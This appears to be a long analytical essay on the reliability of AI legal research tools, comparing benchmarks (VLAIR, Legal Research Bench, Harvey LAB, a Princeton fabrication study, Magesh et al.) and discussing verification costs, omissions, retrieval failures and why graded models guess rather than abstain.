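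Every tool makes errors, so a third standard is whether catching them takes little enough work. An error does most of its damage if a judge relies on it, so a tool is worth using when it saves more work than the checking adds. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the net gain is often negligible, because lawyers have a duty not to mislead the court and must verify more output by hand the more they use AI. For example, if reading each of 20 cited opinions takes 15 minutes, the checking takes five hours, and a tool that saves four hours of research adds an hour of work overall.

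This objection is strong when a lawyer would otherwise have relied on cases they already knew, but weaker when they would have had to find and read 20 new opinions anyway, because the reading is then not extra work. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a practitioner's point of view, objects that the argument lacks new empirical evidence and that firms adopt AI for particular parts of their files, not only for legal research. Omissions are the harder problem for a standard that requires errors to be easy to catch, because finding one means redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save.

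The last standard is that AI should cause no error that changes an outcome. If a court's purpose is to reach the right result, the errors that matter are the ones that make the wrong party win, and a wrong pincite that affects nothing is a nuisance. The legal economist Louis Kaplow supports part of this reasoning in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication* (2015), arguing that accuracy costs money and is worth only as much as its consequences. He adds that minimizing the number of errors is a bad target, because a society could get to zero by abolishing its courts. Writing about decisions such as licenses and permits, he prefers many trivial mistakes to a few momentous ones.

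No court can meet a literal standard of "no error." In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin considers a jury of 25 that would be slightly more accurate than a jury of 12 but much more expensive. He rejects the idea that people have a right to the most accurate procedure possible, but he also rejects setting procedure by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He argues that a wrongly convicted person suffers what he calls a moral harm, the injustice itself, in addition to the pain of the punishment. This harm occurs even if nobody ever discovers the mistake, which is a reason to care about AI errors that no one notices. Dworkin's main example is criminal, but he raises the same problem for civil cases.

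Dworkin argues that a society may accept some risk of unjust results to save money, provided that the rule does not deliberately expose some citizens to a much greater risk of moral harm than others. That condition counts against a lenient standard for tools used mainly by people who cannot afford a lawyer, if the standard leads more of them to lose cases they should have won. It counts equally against banning the tools and leaving the same people without legal help.

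Judging errors by their effect on the outcome also has a practical problem. A signer usually cannot tell in advance which citation will decide the case, and after a one-word ruling nobody else can tell either. If courts excused every invented case that turned out not to matter, signers would have less reason to check their citations, and Kaplow's own approach requires counting that effect on behavior. The outcome standard best explains why errors matter, but signers and courts need a standard they can apply before the ruling. How easily someone can catch an error is a reasonable substitute, as long as omissions are treated separately.

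### Wrong citations and unnecessary "I don't know"s

When a tool returns "I don't know" although the right case was available, its user has to search for the case. A wrong citation can lead to a search by the opponent, a hearing before the judge, a fine for whoever signed the filing and the loss of the client's case. A simple accuracy score counts each error as one failure, so a system that always gives an answer can outscore one that sometimes returns "I don't know".

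Demir instead assigns a penalty of 1 to an unnecessary referral to a human and a penalty of k to a wrong citation. If an answer has a chance q of being wrong, giving it has an expected penalty of kq. Holding it back has an expected penalty of 1 − q, because the referral is unnecessary only if the answer was right. The tool should therefore hold back any answer for which q is greater than 1/(k + 1). It should answer whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong if the two mistakes are equally bad, but only with at least 91 percent confidence if a wrong citation is ten times as bad.

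In Demir's experiment, models had to identify what a cited case had held, and in 31 percent of the questions none of the listed holdings was correct. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, working alone, gave a wrong holding on 18.4 percent of questions and unnecessarily referred another 3.0 percent to a human. When Demir accepted its answers only if a second model agreed, wrong holdings fell to 9.4 percent and unnecessary referrals rose to 12.7 percent. If a wrong holding is k times as bad as an unnecessary referral, Gemini alone does slightly better when k is 1, with 21.4 penalty points per 100 questions against the pair's 22.1. The pair does far better when k is 5, with about 60 points against 95. The two systems break even when k is about 1.08, so the pair does better if a wrong holding is even a tenth worse than an unnecessary referral.

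Demir knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research, and no single value would fit everyone. For a firm with a library, "I don't know" is a small delay. A tenant facing eviction next week may have nowhere else to look, so an unnecessary refusal does more harm, but the tenant is also less able to spot a wrong answer. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose how cautious the tool is. That is sensible, but without sanctions users will tend to pick a k that is too low, because they bear the whole burden of extra lookups and only part of the harm from wrong citations, which also falls on the opponent and the judge. This is one argument for sanctions.

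### Drafting, filing and deciding

One reason to set different standards at different stages is that fewer people are left to catch an error that enters late. Suppose no more than 0.25 percent of citations may be wrong when the judge rules. Under the catch rates assumed earlier, 5 percent can be wrong in a draft, but only 1 percent in a filed brief, because the signer's check is over. If the error first appears in the judge's own ruling, after chambers have finished checking, the limit is 0.25 percent, because only an appeal can then correct it.

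The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) likewise says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and Williams distinguishes an exploratory memo from a filed brief. An advisory committee of the New York courts says that a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment. A more accurate model would not remove that limit, because the parties are entitled to a decision by the judge.

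Drafts can be held to a looser standard, except for omitted authority. Later citation checks will not reveal what the draft left out, so almost all of the omissions can remain when the court rules. A lawyer can reasonably use a tool that produces some bad citations in a first draft, but should search separately for contrary authority before relying on the tool's account of the law.

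## How accurate AI legal research is now

The more often AI tools give a correct and complete account of the law, the less separate searching a lawyer needs to do. Tests published since October 2025 give very different figures. In one, ChatGPT scored 80 percent for accuracy, ahead of practicing lawyers. In another, the best current model fully answers about 56 percent of the questions, and in a third, no system completes more than about 27 percent of the tasks. The tests set different tasks and give credit differently, so interpreting a score requires knowing how the test was graded.

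### Four tools against practicing lawyers

*VLAIR*, a legal research report that the testing company Vals AI published in October 2025, is the one test that compares AI with lawyers. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss helped create 200 questions about US law typical of private practice, with reference answers and expected sources. Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialized products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from a US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions, using any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing where each came from.

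Accuracy counted for 50 percent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 percent and clear presentation for 10 percent. Overall, the AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent and the lawyers scored 69 percent. For accuracy alone, LawSites, a legal technology news site, reports 81 percent for Counsel Stack, 80 for Alexi and ChatGPT, 79 for Midpage and 71 for the lawyers. The specialized products averaged 76 percent on sources and ChatGPT scored 70, a difference Vals attributes to the specialized products' access to proprietary databases.

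Graders gave each answer up to three points, and an answer that reached the correct conclusion with small errors or omissions got two, so an accuracy score of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of the answers were right. Over 200 answers, a tool could score 80 percent with 160 perfect answers and 40 that earned no points, or with 80 perfect answers and 120 that each had a minor flaw, and a lawyer would have to check the work of these two tools very differently.

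Vals suggests that the lawyers scored lower partly because they gave short, direct answers that left out elements of the reference answer. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organizations and trade associations. The lawyers relied on the statute's definition and a single ruling, without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18 percent. The AI products explained the exceptions and scored between 80 and 100 percent. A client running a trade association would need to know those exceptions, so the omission mattered. But a lawyer can normally ask what the client needs, which the test did not allow.

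Another question was about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers scored 100 percent and the AI products between 3 and 80 percent. The lawyers recognized that the question was about selling securities, while the AI products treated it as a real estate question or failed to find the right provisions. Across the whole test, the AI products did better on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points. When the lawyers did better, their average lead was 9 points. Even so, the lawyers received fewer scores of zero, so their weaker answers were more often incomplete than useless.

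According to LawSites, the largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, which own Westlaw and Lexis, did not opt in to the Vals test and gave no reason. A third company, vLex, agreed to take part and then withdrew, saying that the test was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before publication, so the published scores could be higher than the market average if vendors with weaker products are more likely to leave. The results therefore provide little evidence about the products that most American litigators already pay for. In an earlier study of commercial legal tools, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of queries.

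The results are also old. Vals collected the answers in July 2025, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted on the day of publication that vendors would object to the three-month delay. The report is still a useful reminder that human research is far from perfect. But it does not show that AI research is ready to file, because beating a 71 percent average does not make an answer reliable enough.

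### Complete answers to open questions

In October 2026, Drozdov and colleagues at Vals AI published Legal Research Bench, whose all-pass score counts only complete answers with valid sources. Fifteen practicing attorneys wrote and reviewed its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. They invented facts so that a model could not repeat a memorized answer. Each model worked as an agent that could search the web, search court opinions on CourtListener, open pages and look up passages in the documents it had saved. It had three hours per question, though 95 percent of runs took less than about 50 minutes. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. On a trial set of 45 answers, its pass-or-fail decisions matched the majority view of three attorneys 86.7 percent of the time, close to the 87.9 percent agreement among the attorneys.

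One sample question is whether a Virginia trucking company could stop paying rent on two refrigerated trailers it had leased through a finance company, after the compressors failed and the manufacturer went bankrupt. Under Virginia's commercial code it could not, because in this kind of lease the customer must pay whatever the condition of the equipment.

The models failed this question in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one of the 12 required elements. Kimi K2.6 included all 12 but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the case-law database and earned 76 percent of the credit. A lawyer might find any of these answers useful but could not safely rely on any of them without further work.

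GPT-5.5 passed 40.0 percent of the questions, and the difference between that and Opus 4.8's 42.9 percent could be chance. GPT-5.4-mini came last of the 13 models with 12.6 percent. Averaged over all the models, about 27 percent of answers passed. Another 29.5 percent missed at least one of the most heavily weighted elements, which include the central legal conclusion. About 39 percent missed only elements with less weight, but these could still include a specific statute or a controlling case. Only 4.3 percent contained every element but failed because a source was invalid or did not match the authority claimed.

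Without tools, Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent, which was the best of any model without tools but lower than the worst score with them. Some of the drop may come from the rule on sources, because a model cannot easily produce a valid web address from memory. But its partial-credit score also fell, from 85.4 to 63.0 percent, so it got less of the law right too. A chatbot with search turned off is therefore far less reliable on legal questions than the headline score suggests.

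Agents that searched more did not reliably do better. Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5 percent. Drozdov and colleagues found that the stronger agents spent more of their effort reading and verifying authorities instead of repeating searches. A long research log is therefore weak evidence that the research is complete.

### Conflicting authorities

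In the result most relevant to adversarial courts, every model did worse on the 116 questions that required what Drozdov and colleagues call reconciliation. In these questions, the model had to combine several authorities or resolve a conflict between them, such as a disagreement between courts or an overlap between two sets of rules. The models passed 20.4 percent of these questions and 29.9 percent of the rest. Longer lists of required elements do not explain the gap, because the reconciliation questions had slightly fewer elements on average, and the gap remained after the researchers controlled for the length of the list and the number of sources.

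Contested motions probably involve conflicts like these more often than ordinary legal questions do, because when the authorities all agree, one side will often settle or drop the point. A tool's average score on legal research therefore likely overstates how well it will do on the questions parties dispute. The VLAIR results are consistent with this: scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction. However, that finding rests on only 14 questions, and ChatGPT's average did not fall.

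By contrast, questions about whether a rule was still good law were no harder than average. The models passed 28.7 percent of them, even though CourtListener has no citator. The agents may have found later decisions through ordinary searches, or the wording of the questions may have prompted them to look. A lawyer who asks for supporting cases without mentioning later history doesn't give the model that hint, so this result may not carry over to everyday use.

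### How much newer models have improved

All the models in the paper came out between February and June 2026. Drozdov and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard, where Gemini 4 Carbon led on November 5 with 55.77 percent. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 55.29 percent.

The leaderboard uses only the 208 questions of the private test set, while the paper's main results use all 413. The smaller set seems about as hard as the full one, since Opus 4.8 got 43.75 percent on the leaderboard, less than a point above its score in the paper. Opus 4.8 passed 91 of the 208 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 116, and the three models tied for second place passed 115 each. The standard error of a score near the top is about 3.4 points, so the gaps between the leaders are too small to rank them, but the 12-point rise since Opus 4.8 is probably real.

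Newer models are not always better at legal research. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4 percent, below Opus 4.8, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50.5 percent, below Opus 5. More expensive models do not always score higher either. Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost 59 cents per question, while Claude Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23 for the same score. The lower price could help people who cannot afford expensive research, although they would still need a product that gives the model similar search tools.

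The improvement is uneven across areas of law. On health law, the best models passed 80 percent of the questions. On family law, the best score was 45.5 percent and the average across all models was 15.9 percent. The test set has only 22 family law questions, so these figures are rough. Low scores there are still worrying because many people go through family court without a lawyer, and they would be the least able to notice that an answer was incomplete.

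It is also unclear whether the newest models handle conflicts better than earlier ones, because the leaderboard breaks down results by question type for only 14 models, none of which is a current leader. Those 14 models again did worst on reconciliation questions, scoring 20.7 percent compared with 28.4 percent overall.

### Legal work from a file of documents

Much of a litigator's work involves reading contracts, emails and exhibits. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests this kind of work in litigation, deals and regulatory advice. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 public tasks with over 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. In each task, the model gets a fixed set of documents and short instructions, like those a partner might give an associate, and must produce a finished piece of work, such as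 a memo.

In one task, a company wants to buy a software firm for $458 million, and the model has to find clauses in the firm's contracts that a change of ownership would trigger. The documents contain nine planted issues, which the rubric divides into 57 criteria. For each issue, the model has to write a memo that gets the facts right, rates the severity, works out the financial exposure and recommends what to do. The model passes a task only if it meets every criterion because, Grupen and colleagues argue, one missing risk could change the terms of the deal.

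Two organizations run separate versions of the benchmark on 120 private tasks. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives the models no internet access and uses two other models to grade their work. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led, meeting 96.3 percent of the criteria and passing 27.1 percent of the tasks.

The other version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, uses different software and three judges. It adds a check for hallucinations that compares the finished work with the documents the model received. A single "material" hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, reduces the score for the task to zero. These are some of the results, with each model at its highest effort setting.

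| System | Criteria met | Tasks passed | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 8.9% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Astra for Law is a version of OpenAI's main model for law firms and legal software companies. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the original release as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. The version in the table came out in November. Harvey, which helped design the hallucination check, is building on Astra for Law, and one of the three judges is an OpenAI model. Artificial Analysis reports finding minimal bias by the judges toward their own companies' models.

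Vals warns that the two versions' scores are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' current scores also can't be compared with those in its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (July 2026), when the best model passed 14.2 percent of the tasks and 13 of 28 models passed none. The current version does allow a comparison between two releases by the same company. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, met 90.6 percent of the criteria and passed 8.6 percent of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, met 93.8 percent and passed 15.0 percent, so a gain of about three points in criteria met came with an increase of nearly three quarters in tasks passed.

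### How 94 percent, 21 percent and 0.03 can all be true

Astra for Law's three figures are consistent because they measure different things. The system seems to be nearly perfect on the first measure, to fail most of the time on the second and to almost never make things up on the third.

The first figure counts individual criteria. If a private task has about 60 criteria, as the public ones do, meeting 94.4 percent of them leaves between three and four unmet on average. The second figure counts only tasks that meet every criterion, so a memo fails whether it misses one deadline or ten. The third figure measures how often the work contains a materially misleading statement that the documents do not support. A rate of 0.03 per task is about four such statements across all 120 tasks. A memo with no false statements can still fail because it omits a clause that the buyer needed to know about.

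However, the failures must be clustered in certain tasks. If each criterion had an independent 94.4 percent chance of passing, the chance of passing all 60 would be 0.944^60, or about 3 percent. Astra for Law passed tasks at nearly seven times that rate. In the Vals version, Gemini 4 Argon also passed more tasks than independent errors would predict, 27.1 percent rather than about 10 percent.

One likely reason is that the rubrics split each issue into several criteria. In the software deal, each planted issue accounts for four to nine criteria, so a model that overlooks one contract clause will fail the criteria on its severity, its cost and the recommended response all at once. If the criteria for an issue always passed or failed together and every task had nine issues, the pass rate would be 0.944^9, or about 60 percent. The actual rate is between 3 and 60 percent, so models probably miss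 some issues altogether and get others partly right. Some tasks are harder than others or have fewer criteria, which would also raise the pass rate above 3 percent.

Because unmet criteria cluster, about a fifth of the memos need no correction by the rubric's standard, but nothing distinguishes them from the rest. The others miss about four criteria on average, and these may all concern one issue that the memo doesn't mention. A reviewing lawyer would have to go back to the documents to find that issue, because proofreading the memo line by line would not reveal it.

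The hallucination check compares the work with the source documents, so it may not catch a poor legal conclusion drawn from accurate facts. Some unmet criteria will reflect this kind of mistake rather than an omission. Most of the listed systems have much higher hallucination rates than Astra for Law. Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than Astra but had more than 50 times as many material hallucinations, averaging between one and two per task. A buyer who compared the two only by the share of criteria met would choose the system with more material hallucinations.

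The benchmark takes its facts from a fixed file, so it is more useful for judging how often AI would misstate evidence in a court filing than how often it would get case law wrong. The results suggest that the best systems now rarely invent the contents of an exhibit they have been given, but the benchmark does not measure how often they would miss a controlling decision in a database of millions.

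### Citations from chatbots without research tools

Many people who get into trouble over AI citations ask a chatbot to write the document instead of using an agent with a legal database. To see how often this produces fabricated citations, Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default for free users at some point, and none had the research tools that the models in the other tests used.

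The researchers collected real filings that contained AI-generated errors, worked out what prompts might have produced them, and gave every model the same 92 prompts. One prompt was for an objection to a recommendation that a woman pay the court's filing fees. It included her reasons, among them that she controls little of her household's money, and an instruction to cite relevant cases. The models produced over 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener and Westlaw.

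The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for GPT-4o in August 2024, the lowest in the experiment, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, an increase too large to be plausibly due to chance. If each model wrote one document per prompt, the average document had about 11 citations, of which 0.7 would be fabricated on average at GPT-5.1's rate.

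Case obscurity alone does not explain why the fabrication rate rose. Newer models may cite more obscure cases, which they are less likely to have memorized, and the GPT-3.5 models did mostly cite landmark cases, typically with over 500 later citations. But the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases, with a median as low as 105 later citations, and had the lowest fabrication rates. Liu and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the increase, which would be hard to do with eight models from one company.

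The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so they may involve subjects on which models are especially likely to invent cases. More typical requests might produce lower rates. But the count leaves out real cases that the model misdescribed, so the total share of bad citations was probably higher than the share of fabricated ones.

GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025. The experiment covers none of the several generations OpenAI has released since, including GPT-5.5, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so 6.57 percent should not be taken as ChatGPT's current fabrication rate, particularly when the chatbot searches the web before answering. The experiment does show that newer models do not necessarily fabricate less, so a litigant who got good results from one version has limited reason to trust the next without checking.

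### Which errors are becoming rare

Fabrication is becoming rare when a good model works from documents it has been given or has found. OpenAI's recent models averaged fewer than one material hallucination per ten tasks on Harvey's benchmark. On Legal Research Bench, only a small share of answers failed because of their sources alone. But the improvement depends on both the model and the documents. Several leading models still averaged more than five material hallucinations per ten tasks, and a model without research tools may still cite cases that do not exist. Courts will probably keep seeing fabricated citations from people who use chatbots without research tools, even though the best legal tools produce very few.

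Omission has not declined as much. When a model earns over 80 percent of the credit on a legal question but still fails it, omission is a common reason. The best current models still fall short of a full answer on more than 40 percent of the questions. Omission is worse when authorities conflict, because the model must find both lines of cases and explain which one controls. An answer that covers only one line can mislead the reader about the law even if every sentence in it is accurate.

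Legal Research Bench and Harvey's benchmark show that AI research is often incomplete, but not whether it is worse than a competent lawyer's, because neither has published scores for practicing lawyers under the all-pass rule. A busy associate might well fail many of the same tasks. In the VLAIR study, omissions were one of the main reasons that lawyers scored lower than the AI products.

The test questions also differ from those lawyers ask in litigation. Legal Research Bench uses neutral questions with answers that attorneys could agree on, and Drozdov and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes strategy and judgment under uncertainty. Someone preparing a brief is more likely to ask only for supporting cases, as Schwartz did in *Mata*, so omissions could be more common in practice than on the benchmark. Harvey developed a test of brief writing, LAB: USCL, with a company named Grubel.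 OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) lists OpenAI's own product as a top performer on that test, but a high rank does not show how many of the briefs were complete.

Graders in these tests could see what an answer had left out because experts had already listed what a complete answer required, but people reading a brief don't have such a list.

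## Grounding answers in sources, and declining to answer

Readers would need such a list less if the tools omitted and misstated less. Developers work toward that mainly through retrieval and abstention, where the system declines to answer because it lacks a supported answer.

### How retrieval works, and where it fails in law

A retrieval system turns the user's question into a search, ranks the documents in a database by how well they match it, and passes the best few to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of failures in research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling in spring 2024. Both companies have since released newer products, so the examples are better evidence of how retrieval goes wrong than of how often it does now.

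Deciding what to search for takes some legal analysis. In one test, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI was asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a wrongful death suit after a plane crash. It retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have worked out before searching that the answer depended on the law of negligence.

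Most systems then convert each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar numbers. They search for the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. This can find a relevant case that uses different words from the question. But two legal terms can sound alike and be largely unrelated. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude".

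A similarity search also finds a closest match even when the database contains nothing relevant. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real and obscure Virginia case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in the short opinion.

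Ranking is harder in law than in most fields because the best match in wording may have no authority. Authority depends on which court decided the case, when, and how later courts treated it, and the retrieved passage may mention none of this. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described the Eleventh Circuit's test for causation in certain medical leave claims as unsettled. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen*, the most recent controlling decision, but gave it no more weight than two older rulings from lower courts that took a different view.

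Next, the model has to interpret the passages. An opinion usually describes the losing side's arguments and the earlier law before it announces a ruling, so a passage can clearly state a rule that the court went on to reject. Lexis+ AI cited a California decision, *People v. Lopez*, for a rule that lets police search parts of a car when the driver cannot produce identification. *Lopez* overturned that rule, which came from an earlier case, *Arturo D.* Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that the court in *United States v. Winter Rose Old Rock* had recognized a federal statute as unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

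A citator may not expose this kind of mistake. In a trial run before the main study, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it linked to was still good law and had a positive mark in Shepard's, but the answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older decision that the Supreme Court had overruled.

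The last step is to write the answer and attach citations. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red flag in KeyCite. If so, this safeguard removed citations from the sentences that most needed checking.

### What the 2024 tests found

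The study used 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions publicly before the study, so they could not select the ones on which the tools failed.

Researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the point of the question or gave no source for its main claims.

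| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

A legal research tool can decline often and still be unreliable when it does answer. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without any documents, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely because it gave so many incomplete answers. It hallucinated in nearly half of its remaining answers, about the same share as Westlaw's tool and more than twice that of Lexis+ AI.

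The products also failed for different reasons. Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the list of documents the tool had retrieved. For Lexis+ AI, a failure to find the right sources contributed to 47 percent of the hallucinations and faulty reasoning to 28 percent. For Westlaw's tool, the figures were 20 and 61 percent. These figures are informed guesses, because the researchers could not see which passages reached the model, and one answer could have several causes. But they suggest that better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more, while Westlaw's tool often retrieved useful documents and misread them. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a false statement.

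The tools did best on questions with a false premise. For example, when the researchers asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI explained that negligence cannot do so and cited cases. This is mildly encouraging for people who ask only for authority that supports their side, at least when the law is clearly against them.

### The vendors' objections, and newer products

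The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on the company's practice guides rather than a full database of cases. In its *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters objected that it had not built the product for research in primary law and had designed it to decline questions outside those guides. The objection was fair, but the researchers had asked three times for access to the Westlaw tool and the company had refused. According to LawSites, Thomson Reuters granted access shortly after the first version came out. The researchers then found that the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools.

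In a second reply, Thomson Reuters reported that the Westlaw tool was about 90 percent accurate in internal tests. It suggested that the researchers had used types of question its customers rarely or never ask. The company's tests are not public, so outsiders can't compare the two sets of questions. Magesh and colleagues accept that their figures do not estimate the error rate in everyday use, because they deliberately chose difficult questions. Both figures could therefore be roughly right. Still, the tools also hallucinated often on the general research questions, so unusual questions can't be the whole explanation. The hard questions are also probably closer to what parties dispute in court.

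In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis promised "not perfection", only that all linked citations are "hallucination-free". This seems to mean that each link leads to a real document. The answer about Judge Wilgarten meets that standard, and Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet it too.

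Dahn (2024), head of Westlaw product management, argues in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* that the errors do little harm because a lawyer who reads the cited sources will usually notice a wrong reference or a stray false sentence. Lawyers already use treatises this way, although treatises can be out of date or mistaken. But Dahn concedes that some answers are wrong from start to finish and that reading their cited sources does not always reveal it. He also writes that lawyers would still need to check every answer even if errors fell to 1 percent. On this account of how to use the tools, which is reasonable, retrieval helps lawyers begin their research faster but does not replace it.

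LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Lexis's Protégé came out in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025, and advises reading the 2024 results with caution. Neither company took part in the later Vals comparison with lawyers, so public evidence about the newer products comes mainly from court cases. In *U.S. v. Farris* (April 2026), the Sixth Circuit dealt with briefs that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. Demir mentions a similar case from October 2026, *Mercante v. Tarzia*, in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

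Two cases cannot show how often this happens, but they fit what one would expect from retrieval, which supplies real cases and leaves the model to describe them. Agents should reduce failures at the search stage, because they can detect that a first search went wrong and try another. Searching again does not fix the problem when the model misreads the right document.

### Why models guess

When a search finds nothing suitable, the system should report that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

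Suppose a model has a probability *q* of answering a question correctly. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A guess then has an expected score of *q*, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If developers adjust their models to score well on such tests, they will tend to produce models that guess.

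Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *m* points, and abstaining scores zero, a guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − *m*(1 − *q*). This is positive only when *q* is greater than *m*/(*m* + 1). With a penalty of nine points, a model should answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. At 80 percent, a guess would score 0.8 − 9 × 0.2, or −1, on average, so abstaining is better. The threshold has the same form as the one for weighing wrong citations against unnecessary referrals. Kalai and colleagues add that the test instructions should state the penalty, so that a model can adapt to it and developers can agree on what a good score is.

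OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model is more accurate by two percentage points, but if a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and the older one −51.

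Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". The stricter legal tests have the same flaw, because under an all-pass score a model fails for reporting that it found no controlling authority, just as it fails for a confident wrong answer. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a better expected score than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing.

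Models often have to guess because some facts follow no pattern and cannot be inferred from other facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that, after the first stage of training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least as high as the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of a rarely cited decision are similar, since nothing about the parties predicts them.

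The argument that grading encourages guessing is persuasive, but it rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, and it does not measure how much of the guessing would stop if the grading changed. OpenAI's own example also shows that developers can resist this incentive by releasing a model that abstains on half of the questions and accepting a slightly lower accuracy score.

### When the right holding is missing

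In October 2026, Demir tested whether models decline to answer when the right legal authority is not available. The experiment builds on CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions taken from US court opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short parenthetical stating what the cited case held. CaseHOLD removes the parenthetical, and the model must pick it from five candidates. The other four are similarly worded holdings of other cases.

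Demir added a sixth option, that none of the listed holdings was the right one. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option the right answer. Demir then tested six ordinary language models and four decision models, which return a probability for each option. These are some of the results.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained when one was right |
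|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 85.6% | 2.1% |

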